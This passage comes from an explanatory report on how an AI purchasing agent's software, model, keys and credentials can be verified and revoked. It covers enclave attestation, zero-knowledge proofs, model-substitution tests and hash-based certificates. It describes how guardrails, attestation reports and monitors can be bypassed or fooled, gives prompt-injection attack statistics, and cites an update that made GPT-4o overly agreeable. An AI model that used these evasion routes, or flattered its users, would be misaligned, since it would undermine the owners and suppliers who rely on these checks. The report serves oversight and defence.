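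A key can stay listed after the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. If someone finds a way to break that kind of enclave, the contract will keep accepting the key until the owner removes it. The manufacturer may also discontinue that type of enclave. Acharya gives Intel's SGX as an example, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel is replacing it with the newer TDX. A contract that can read only SGX reports would need new code.

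The enclave is optional in TIVA, and without it the wallet checks only signatures and payments, like any other wallet. Acharya discusses the threats in words and reports no tests of a working wallet. Acharya is also too optimistic in claiming that a thief who steals the agent's key gains nothing without the credential in which the owner authorises the agent. That credential isn't secret, and a thief who can copy a key from a server can probably copy the credential too.

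Acharya also mentions Shade, a system on the NEAR blockchain that has several enclaves sign each transaction, so an attacker must break more than one. This protects against a faulty enclave, but a misleading web page could fool every copy of the agent at once.

### Proof that a safety check ran

A measurement of private code means little to a supplier, so Jin and colleagues measure only a public program that surrounds the private agent. This wrapper contains a guardrail, software that checks the agent's answers and, where needed, its tool use. The enclave measures the wrapper before loading the private agent. Each report then shows that an answer passed through the published guardrail, while the agent stays secret.

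The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 trials and the agent's answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. Guardrail checks and answers took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the enclave needs far more memory. That is a small expense for an agent that places orders worth hundreds of dollars.

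A guardrail can run exactly as published and still miss much unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and test against it until an unsafe answer gets through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text instructions. They warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

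Llama Guard is a language model, and in this test it ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service called OpenRouter. The report therefore showed that the wrapper had sent its questions to OpenRouter and requested Llama Guard, but it could not show which model replied.

### Broken processors and diverted connections

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened trust in these processors, because someone with access to a server could extract the keys that sign its reports. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Two more disclosures followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another physical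 attack, which can forge reports on Intel's TDX, and *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's protection that needs no physical access.

The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. It is much less reassuring to the purchasing agent's owner, who wants the report as protection against the operator. If the operator owns the server, the person with the strongest reason to forge a report also has physical access to the machine. The owner would do better to insist that the agent run on the servers of a cloud company with no stake in its purchases.

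A genuine report can also mislead a supplier about which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can let a customer check a genuine server and then receive the customer's data on a different, compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, because the report identifies the software, not the server. A supplier could lose a confidential price list this way. An order signed with a key that never leaves the enclave should be safer, since diverting a connection doesn't give the attacker that key.

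### When the model runs somewhere else

If the purchasing agent sends its prompts to an AI company, hardware attestation of the agent covers the code that sends the prompts and reads the replies, but not the model that makes the decision.

An agent often reaches its model through a gateway, a service that passes prompts to one of several AI companies. The gateway's owner can choose a cheaper model, change the reply or falsify the bill. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 such services, which found that some inserted malicious code into replies. In one case, money left a wallet that the study's researchers had set up.

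Wang and Tian propose running the part of the gateway that handles prompts in an enclave. The agent's operator first checks a report from the enclave, then sends its prompt with a list of permitted routes. Each route specifies an AI company, a model, an account and a web address. The list also states when a second route is allowed, for example only if the first times out. After the reply, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the amount of text the AI company says it processed, the expected charge and a hash of the complete reply. The operator's software accepts the result only if the record fits the list.

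In controlled tests of the software, this added less than half a millisecond to nearly all requests, so delay is not the main obstacle. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves also completed 30 live requests.

Wang and Tian's system does not verify what the AI company does with a prompt. Their record can prove that the prompt went to the right company and that nobody altered the reply on the way back. But if the company answers with a smaller model under the advertised name, the record will still show the advertised name. The company could run the model in its own enclave, but if the weights are secret, customers would have to ask the company which measurement to expect.

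### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe how an AI company would use one:

1. The company publishes the model's architecture A, which includes the number and size of its layers. It also publishes a commitment Com(W) to the weights W, for example their hash. The company can't change the weights later without a mismatch.
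2. A customer sends a prompt x.
3. The company returns an answer y and a proof π.
4. The customer's software computes Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which comes out as "accept" or "reject".

For a sound proof system, "accept" means, apart from a negligible chance of error:

there are weights W that match Com(W), and with them A produces y from x

The customer doesn't have to trust a processor, so physical access to the server no longer matters. But the calculation must be exactly repeatable, so the company has to run the model in simplified arithmetic with public rounding rules and derive any random choices from a number it has committed to.

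Producing the proof takes a long time. Gong and colleagues cite one system that needs just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes. Another needs about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The largest current models have many times more parameters. A supplier can't reasonably wait that long to confirm an order for 180 USDC, and the proof would be far too slow for a data lookup that costs a few cents.

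Random spot checks are more practical, because the company can answer at once and produce a proof later if someone asks for it. Suppose a customer demands a proof for a random 5% of answers, and the company used the wrong weights for 50 of them. The chance that at least one of the 50 comes up is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The company can't produce a valid proof for that answer, but the customer learns of the substitution only afterwards, when the agent may already have paid.

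A valid proof also doesn't show that the weights belong to the model the buyer has in mind. Gong and colleagues show that a company can advertise a large model, run it at the cost of a much smaller one and still produce valid proofs. The answer does follow from the committed weights, but those weights may belong to a less capable model than the published size suggests. The researchers found that explanations by Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, and the data company CoinGecko wrongly assume that a model's published size guarantees its capability.

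This result applies to companies that keep their weights private and don't link them to a known model. If the weights are public, a customer can compute the commitment and compare it with the company's, but with a secret model the customer would again have to rely on someone's word, in this case that of a person who has inspected the weights.

The purchasing agent's prompts contain the owner's instructions and perhaps the highest price the owner will pay, and in the arrangement above, whoever checks the proof knows the prompt. The operator could check the AI company's proofs, but a supplier would need a more elaborate proof that also hides part of the prompt. Even that proof would cover only the model's answer, not what the agent's other software did with it.

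### Testing the model from outside

An outside test needs no special processor and no help from the AI company. The tester sends questions and looks at the answers.

Model equality testing, published in 2025, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the same model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the test found 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the original weights. A later method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one answer per question from the service and compares it with many from the trusted copy.

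A mismatch doesn't have to mean fraud. An honest company may run a model at a different temperature (a setting for how random its answers are), discourage repeated words or add its own instructions. A dishonest company can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, present a test for such partial substitution. It works in five steps:

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
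2. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising it would find each answer.
3. The tester picks the temperature at which the answers as a whole are about as surprising as they should be. This removes most of the effect of harmless settings.
4. The tester counts the answers that are still far too surprising.
5. The tester compares the count with a threshold. To set it, the tester puts the model's own answers through the same procedure under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

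The score in steps 2 to 4 is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the tokens of an answer, which are words or parts of words. For each token, s is how surprising it was, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise if the model itself had chosen the token. An answer counts as far too surprising if z is above 3.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate for each service was at most 6.9%, below the researchers' 10% limit. They then simulated services that used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, with a median of 99%. A test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When the researchers adapted the two older tests to allow for the same harmless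 settings, neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests.

The threshold explains most of the misses. In one setting, the test flagged a substitution only if at least 8 of the 200 answers stood out. With 10% substitution, 20 answers come from the other model, so about 8 of those 20 have to stand out, and with 5% it would have to be 8 of 10. A closely related model may not produce that many. When the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

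The test also depends on the tester's list of legitimate settings. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% in one of the four test conditions.

The purchasing agent's operator could use API-TAIL to check the AI company if the model's weights are public. The test suits a supplier much less well, because the supplier reaches the model only through an agent with its own instructions. When a service added its own instructions, the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. A supplier's test would therefore probably flag an agent even if it were running exactly the model it claims to run.

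Bruckner's test checks which model is running without needing its weights. It asks for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. Each gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern of its one-word answers works like a fingerprint. The tester compares this pattern with one from a source they trust, such as the developer's own service. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 questions, both rates were 10.6%.

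Error rates of this size matter if most services are honest. Suppose 5 of 100 services cheat. With a 7.3% error rate, the test would flag about 5 cheats and 7 honest services, so more than half of the flagged services would be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to test again, but not to cancel a contract. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer. A dishonest operator might recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model, although Bruckner expects varied wording to make this hard.

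No outside test can identify the model behind a single order. If 10% of requests go to a cheaper model, a supplier may learn that this is happening, but not whether the cheaper model placed today's 500 USDC order.

### The ABCD framework's behavioural fingerprint

A supplier could watch an agent's ordinary work instead of asking it special questions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes this idea in its ABCD framework, which describes an agent by its algorithm, behaviour, cryptographic keys and delegated authority. The algorithmic part contains the hash of the model's weights, but outsiders can't see which weights are running, so the framework relies on behaviour to reveal that the model has been replaced. It leaves out enclaves so that it can work on any computer.

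The behavioural fingerprint consists of measures such as response time, the share of requests the agent refuses and its average trade size. Each has a normal value and a tolerance τ. The check raises an alarm if, for any measure,

|observed value − normal value| > τ

Ramil and colleagues prove that this check detects a replaced model, assuming the replacement moves at least one measure beyond its tolerance. The check raises an alarm in exactly that case, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. The proof also uses the fact that different weights have different hashes, but this doesn't help with detection, since nobody can hash the running weights.

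The researchers reply that the theorem is conditional, not circular, like proofs about signatures that assume certain calculations are hard. The reply is logically sound, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the assumptions behind signatures, whereas Ramil and colleagues report no measurements of how often a new model changes an agent's response time or refusal rate. They accept that this question is open, and that a replacement goes undetected if every measure stays within its tolerance. API-TAIL examines every word of an answer and still missed the previous version of Qwen, which suggests that replacements with closely related models could often go undetected.

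Their example is a hypothetical trading agent that normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45 milliseconds. The check raises an alarm at 280 milliseconds but not at 230. A slow network could also cause the 280-millisecond response, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone replaced the model.

The length of the observation period matters too. Suppose a supplier monitors the purchasing agent's average response time over the past 30 days, and the agent switches to a model that is 80 milliseconds slower. After d days, the average has risen by 80 × d/30 milliseconds, which first exceeds 45 milliseconds on day 17. By then the agent could have spent 8,500 USDC under its daily limit. A shorter period would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms, a trade-off that Ramil and colleagues acknowledge.

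In the framework, the agent signs its own performance figures, which stops others from altering them but doesn't stop a dishonest operator from signing false ones. A supplier can safely rely only on what it can observe itself, such as how quickly the agent replies and what it orders.

### Knowing what runs and knowing what it will do

The five events that can befall the purchasing agent show how differently the methods work:

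| Event | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Test from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Detects it if the measurement includes the weights | Detects it if the old weights' commitment is known | Often detects it, after many requests |
| Edited instructions or tools | Detects it if the report includes them | Detects new instructions if the proof covers them, but not new tools | May raise an alarm without showing the cause |
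| Copied key | Makes copying much harder | Helps only if every order needs a proof | Doesn't detect it |
| New owner | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it |
| Misled agent or lost memory | Doesn't detect a misled agent | Doesn't detect a misled agent | Unlikely to detect it |

If a supplier overcame every difficulty in the table and knew the purchasing agent's exact code, weights, instructions and tools, someone could test an identical copy, and the results would apply to the agent placing the orders.

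Like good ratings, though, good test results on ordinary invoices would be little help in predicting how the agent would handle an invoice that an attacker had written to mislead it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that attackers can inject instructions or abuse an agent's tools without changing the model. The measurement would stay the same, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the approved model had produced the harmful answer.

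An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Lobstar Wilde's maker had chosen the agent's software and didn't need proof of what it was running. A report from an enclave could have confirmed that the same program was running before and after the crash, but it could not have shown that the agent would forget it held 52 million tokens and give them all away.

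## What should happen to credentials and limits when an agent is changed?

A credential about an agent's software needs a rule for when it is no longer valid. The builder's statement about version 2.3 of the purchasing agent contains a manifest hash, and someone has to decide which parts of the agent the manifest should list. If it lists every part, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions voids the statement. But if it lists only the program, the statement stays valid even when the operator replaces the model and rewrites the instructions.

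Researchers have proposed several lists between these extremes, but none solves the problem alone. An agent can keep the same name through every update, but statements about its software should lapse when the software changes. The owner should also lower the agent's spending limit until someone has checked the new version.

### What goes into the hash

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, separates what an agent can do from what it is working on. Its tools and their permissions determine which actions are possible. Conversations, memories and user instructions only influence which action it chooses, and they change with every task. Zhou's "capability-bound certificate" therefore contains a hash of each tool's identifier, version, code and permissions, and names the model in a separate field. When the agent requests access to something, a verifier recomputes the hash from the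 tools the agent has at that moment:

access is possible only if hash(current tools) = hash in the certificate

If the two differ, the agent gets no access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

Zhou tested this on a team of five research agents that used real Claude models. The seven staged attacks included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and running a different model from the one named in the certificate. The system detected all seven attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs. OAuth, a common standard for granting access, detected none of the attacks. In one attack the certificate looked fine, and only rerunning the declared model on the stored input exposed the false output.

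The certificate has no field for the agent's standing instructions, so it would stay valid even if someone added an instruction to send every order to the most expensive supplier. For a closed-source tool, such as a supplier's ordering system, the hash covers only the name, version and public description, so the tool's owner can change the code unnoticed. Frequent updates are a problem too. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Computers can handle that easily, but a person approving each one would have ten approvals a week for a single agent. Zhou suggests certificates that accept a range of tool versions or renew themselves automatically, but both give up some of the human control the design is meant to provide.

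*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) requires an agent to read and accept a service's terms of use before using the service. Each acceptance records a hash of the agent's model identifier, tools and reasoning settings, which include its instructions. If the hash changes, the agent has to go through the terms again before its next request. Kadaboina includes this step because a replacement model may understand the same terms differently. For example, an agent that agreed not to aggregate customer data might be replaced by one with a narrower idea of aggregation. A new principal also has to accept the terms, which would cover the sale of the purchasing agent.

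Kadaboina checked these rules with a program that tries every sequence of events with up to three new versions of the terms and two changes to the agent. In those sequences, a changed agent never used the service without accepting the terms again. However, as Kadaboina acknowledges, the agent reports its own hash and the supplier can't verify it. A dishonest operator can therefore change the agent and keep sending the old hash.

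Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, deliberately keep one identity through upgrades. They work on robots, whose safety certificates, insurance records and regulatory filings may all refer to a particular identity. If every upgrade created a new identity, a fleet of a million self-driving vehicles with weekly upgrades would produce a million new identities a week, and updating the records for each could take hours or days. The researchers compute the identity like this:

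identity = hash(instructions, environment policy, runtime policy, capability names, persona, runtime version)

The hash includes the name of a capability, such as "grasp", but not its version. During an upgrade, the system tries out the new version, then either adopts it or goes back to the old one. In 100 upgrades of a simulated robot arm, the identity never changed. With version numbers in the hash, every upgrade produced three identities, one before the trial, one during it and one after.

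This outcome follows from the choice of fields, and the researchers themselves warn that "Identity invariance is not behavioural invariance". A new version of "grasp" may grip much harder under the same identity. The purchasing agent's "compare prices" tool could likewise start always picking the same supplier. The model isn't one of the six fields, so replacing it wouldn't change the identity.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, check the agent before its model runs. Separate software compares the model, selected tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. The researchers simulated attacks on agents built on five different models, with up to 75 trials for each kind of attack:

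| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Someone edits the instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Data that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |

The replacement model did its work, so nothing in its behaviour led anyone to stop it. The 100% figures are less informative, because comparing two values always reveals a difference if both are accurate. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the computer running the agent reports what is running, and they accept that a compromised computer can report falsely. The purchasing agent's operator controls that computer. Speed isn't an obstacle, since the design's checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request in total.

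A draft standard posted in the *ERC-8004* forum thread in May 2026 only records changes. After each significant action, the agent's software adds an entry to a public log, with a hash of the model, its provider, the agent's declared data sources and its rules for calls from other agents. Anyone can see when the hash changes, but the agent keeps working.

| Design | What the hash or check covers | What it leaves out | What happens after a mismatch |
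|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificates | Tools and permissions, with the model in a separate field | Instructions, memory | The agent loses access until someone authorises the change |
| Anumati | Model, tools, instructions, settings | Memory | The agent has to accept the terms again |
| ICAN-Deploy | Instructions, policies, persona, capability names, runtime version | Model, capability versions, memory | The agent gets a new identity |
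| ATI | Model, selected tools, instructions | Memory | The software refuses the request |
| Forum draft | Model, provider, data sources, rules for other agents | Instructions, memory | The log shows a new hash |

### Agents that keep learning

None of the five designs covers the contents of an agent's memory. This gap matters most for agents that learn as they work. ASPIRE, a robot agent from Nvidia, writes new skills from records of its own attempts and keeps the ones that pass tests. This raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%.

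Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, argue that existing safeguards can't keep up with such agents. All four authors also worked on ICAN-Deploy, and they criticise kinds of safeguard rather than the other designs in the table by name. A credential based on a hash of the agent's weights or code fails at the first update. Rechecking the agent after every change keeps the evidence current, but doesn't establish that it is still the agent the owner authorised. A name alone remains valid after every change, but only because it certifies nothing about the agent.

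One proposal is to hash a written commitment instead of the software. The commitment states the agent's purpose, what it must never do, its powers and capabilities, what kinds of memory it keeps, and who may change the commitment. The agent may learn anything that stays within these bounds, and a log records what it learns. Any change that widens the bounds needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash. For example, a purchasing agent could learn without approval that one supplier delivers late on Fridays, but it would need a signature to use a second bank account.

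The argument is strong for memory. After a rushed order, the purchasing agent might write itself a note that it can skip the price comparison when an order is urgent. That note works like a new instruction, but it wouldn't change any hash in the table.

The argument is weaker for tools. According to Qin, Luan and colleagues, a new capability never triggers a new authorisation under ordinary delegated permissions. It does under Zhou's certificates, because the hash changes when a learned skill becomes a tool. But a harmless correction to an old tool changes the hash too, so a verifier can't tell from the hash alone whether the agent gained any power.

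Their proposal depends on telling these two kinds of change apart. They tested several monitors against 32 disguised attempts to exceed an agent's bounds. A monitor that looked only at the names of actions let 75% of them through, while one that traced what each action did as it ran let none through. No monitor can do this for every possible program, so they recommend restricting agents to a small set of well-defined actions.

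A payment is already such an action, since it consists of a token, a recipient and an amount. The purchasing agent's smart account therefore does much of what *Governable Individuals* proposes. Whatever the agent learns, it can't raise its daily limit without the owner's key. Its emails to suppliers are much harder to classify. The proposal also has the operator sign changes, but the purchasing agent's owner needs protection from the operator, so the owner should keep the key that signs them.

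Qin, Luan and colleagues are right that none of the other designs suits a learning agent if one credential has to do everything. But a supplier can't judge how well the current version fills orders from a commitment about what the agent may do. For that, the supplier needs a statement that lapses when the software changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a similar division between a stable identity record and narrow permissions that expire quickly.

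Keeping an agent's identity record stable through a change is easier than showing that the agent still behaves the same way. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes moving an agent with long-term memory from a GPT-5.6 model to Claude Opus 5 and changing the software that runs it, while its identity record stayed exactly the same. The experiment didn't establish that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

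### Models that change under the same name

A manifest can list a hosted model only by name, so its value depends on what the AI company discloses about changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
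| A central list of the versions that general names currently stand for | 2 of 9 |
| Enough information to confirm that the model in use is the one in the published safety tests | 0 of 9 |

A general name such as "deepseek-chat" is the riskiest kind to put in a manifest, because it has referred to several versions of the model since it became available in May 2024.

A dated model name is better, but the system behind it can still change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and tracked the code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system's configuration. None of the names, including the dated ones, was stable enough to rely on. A new code may reflect only a change to the servers, so this doesn't prove that the models behaved differently, but the operator can't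 tell which kind of change occurred.

Some unannounced changes affect behaviour. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout. A purchasing agent using a model changed in this way might accept a supplier's first price more readily, even though its manifest hash and the builder's statement would still be valid.

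The operator can watch for such changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how an ordinary customer can do this cheaply by querying the model once at the start and again later. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block a new model until it meets the operator's standards. A gate works only if the operator can keep using the old model in the meantime. If the AI company has already replaced it, the operator can only pause the agent or switch to another model.

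The AI company is in the best position to give notice of a change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to signal "material changes", such as fine-tuning, so that others know when to recheck an agent's credentials. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that new capabilities, a measured shift in behaviour or a changed component should trigger disclosure or new tests. They also found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive uses in their terms, which may discourage outsiders from testing for changes.

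### Deciding which changes matter

If every small edit needs approval, people stop reading what they approve. Kadaboina built a system that asked users to accept each new version of a company's terms, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the page. Qin, Luan and colleagues suggest a lighter form of approval for routine changes within a range the owner has already accepted.

Someone still has to decide what is routine. Kadaboina leaves this open, noting that a small edit to the instructions may make no difference to how an agent reads a supplier's terms, while a new model almost certainly does. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) offers a way to measure it. Even an unchanged agent varies from run to run, so a change counts only if it exceeds that normal variation:

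difference between old and new version > difference between repeated runs of the old version

Suppose the operator runs the old version twice on 200 past orders, and the two runs choose different suppliers in 6 of them. If the new version chooses a different supplier from the old one in 7 orders, the update has probably changed little. If it does so in 40, earlier test results are a poor guide to the new version. Supplier choice is only one measure, and the proposal uses a separate model to score the agent's answers on several.

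A test can also miss differences that its questions don't cover. Qin, Luan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 questions, and both models gave the same answer to each one. An operator who relied on that test wouldn't notice a switch from one company's model to the other's.

### Updating the purchasing agent

A planned update could go like this:

1. The operator announces the new version a day ahead, with its manifest hash, and compares it with the old version on past orders.
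2. The owner creates a session key for the new version. It starts working the next day, expires after seven days and allows 50 USDC a day instead of 500.
3. When the new key starts working, the owner revokes the old one. If both stayed active with separate limits, the agent could spend 550 USDC a day.
4. The builder withdraws its statement about version 2.3 and, if it has checked the new version, issues another.
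5. If the orders are correct, the owner issues a key with a higher limit.

The upgrade delay in Starknet Agentic's smart account applies only to the wallet's own code. A smart contract cannot delay the installation of a new model on the operator's server, but the owner can delay the new version's access to money by giving it a session key with a later start time. This works only if the operator is honest about the change, because an operator who secretly replaces the model can keep using the old key.

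**Expiry** helps against a secret replacement. If each session key lasts only a week, the operator has to request a new one every week, and the owner can require new evidence of what is running before granting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found almost no work on making an agent's access tokens expire when its authority ends.

**Lower limits** reduce the cost of a bad update. Under the formula for spending caps, a seven-day key with a limit of 50 USDC a day can lose at most 400 USDC, compared with 4,000 at the normal limit. The trial also produces evidence. If the agent fills n orders without a mistake, the owner can be 99% confident that its error rate is at most

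1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Zhou uses this formula for checks on a model's answers, but it applies to orders too. After 50 correct orders the bound is about 9%, and after 200 it is about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that later orders resemble the small ones in the trial.

Revocation is for unplanned changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a changed model or prompt, poisoned memory, leaked credentials and unusual activity as reasons to revoke an agent's authority. It also recommends a "suspended" state, so that an owner can stop an agent immediately without deleting its records.

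No single action revokes all of the purchasing agent's credentials. The owner revokes the session key, the DID's administrator removes the signing key, and the builder withdraws its statement, each with its own delay. The owner should start with the session key, because that stops new payments. Starknet Agentic's account can cancel all its session keys in one transaction. Nguyen and Husain's design gives each organisation its own revocation list, but they didn't measure how long recovery takes after someone steals a key.

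*Always-On Agents* describes a risk of restoring an agent from a saved copy. The agent may repeat earlier requests in slightly different words, so the receiving service treats them as new. If the operator restores the purchasing agent to Monday's state, it may pay Tuesday's invoices again. A rule against paying an invoice number twice would help only if the restoration left its list of paid invoices intact.

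### What remains after each event

The table below shows what happens to the purchasing agent's safeguards in each of the five events if nobody revokes or updates anything. It assumes that a smart contract enforces the spending limit and that suppliers require a new hardware attestation with each order. "Holds" means the safeguard still works as before. "Lapses" means its check now fails. "Misleads" means the check still succeeds, but a supplier would draw a false conclusion from it.

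| Event | Signature | Developer attestation | Ownership record | Spending limit | Proof of the running software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Holds | Misleads, because version 2.3 no longer places the orders | Holds | Holds | Lapses if it covers the model itself, but misleads if it covers only the name |
| Edited instructions or tools | Holds | Misleads, for the same reason | Holds, though the registration file may be out of date | Holds for payments, but not for what a new tool does elsewhere | Lapses if it covers the edited part, otherwise misleads |
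| Copied key | Misleads, because the thief's orders pass too | Misleads, because the thief can show the same statement | Holds, unless the key also controls the token | Holds, and restricts the thief as well | Holds, because the thief can't produce a matching report |
| New owner | Misleads, if the seller's agent keeps ordering | Holds for the original software, but not for a program the buyer substitutes | Holds if the token moves, but misleads if someone buys the whole company | Holds for the seller's account, but the buyer has to set a new one | Holds, but shows nothing about the owner |
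| Misled agent or lost memory | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

When an operator replaces an agent's model or edits its instructions, only the proof of the running software lapses automatically. Every other check will still succeed, so a supplier that doesn't ask for this proof won't learn of the change from them.

The developer attestation misleads most often, but the builder could improve it by making it valid only alongside a new hardware attestation that matches its manifest hash. Editing the agent's instructions would then break the match immediately. Changing the model would too, unless an AI company changed a hosted model without changing its name.

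In the last row, every check passes even if the agent is paying the same invoice for the third time. Of the five safeguards, only the spending limit reduces that loss.
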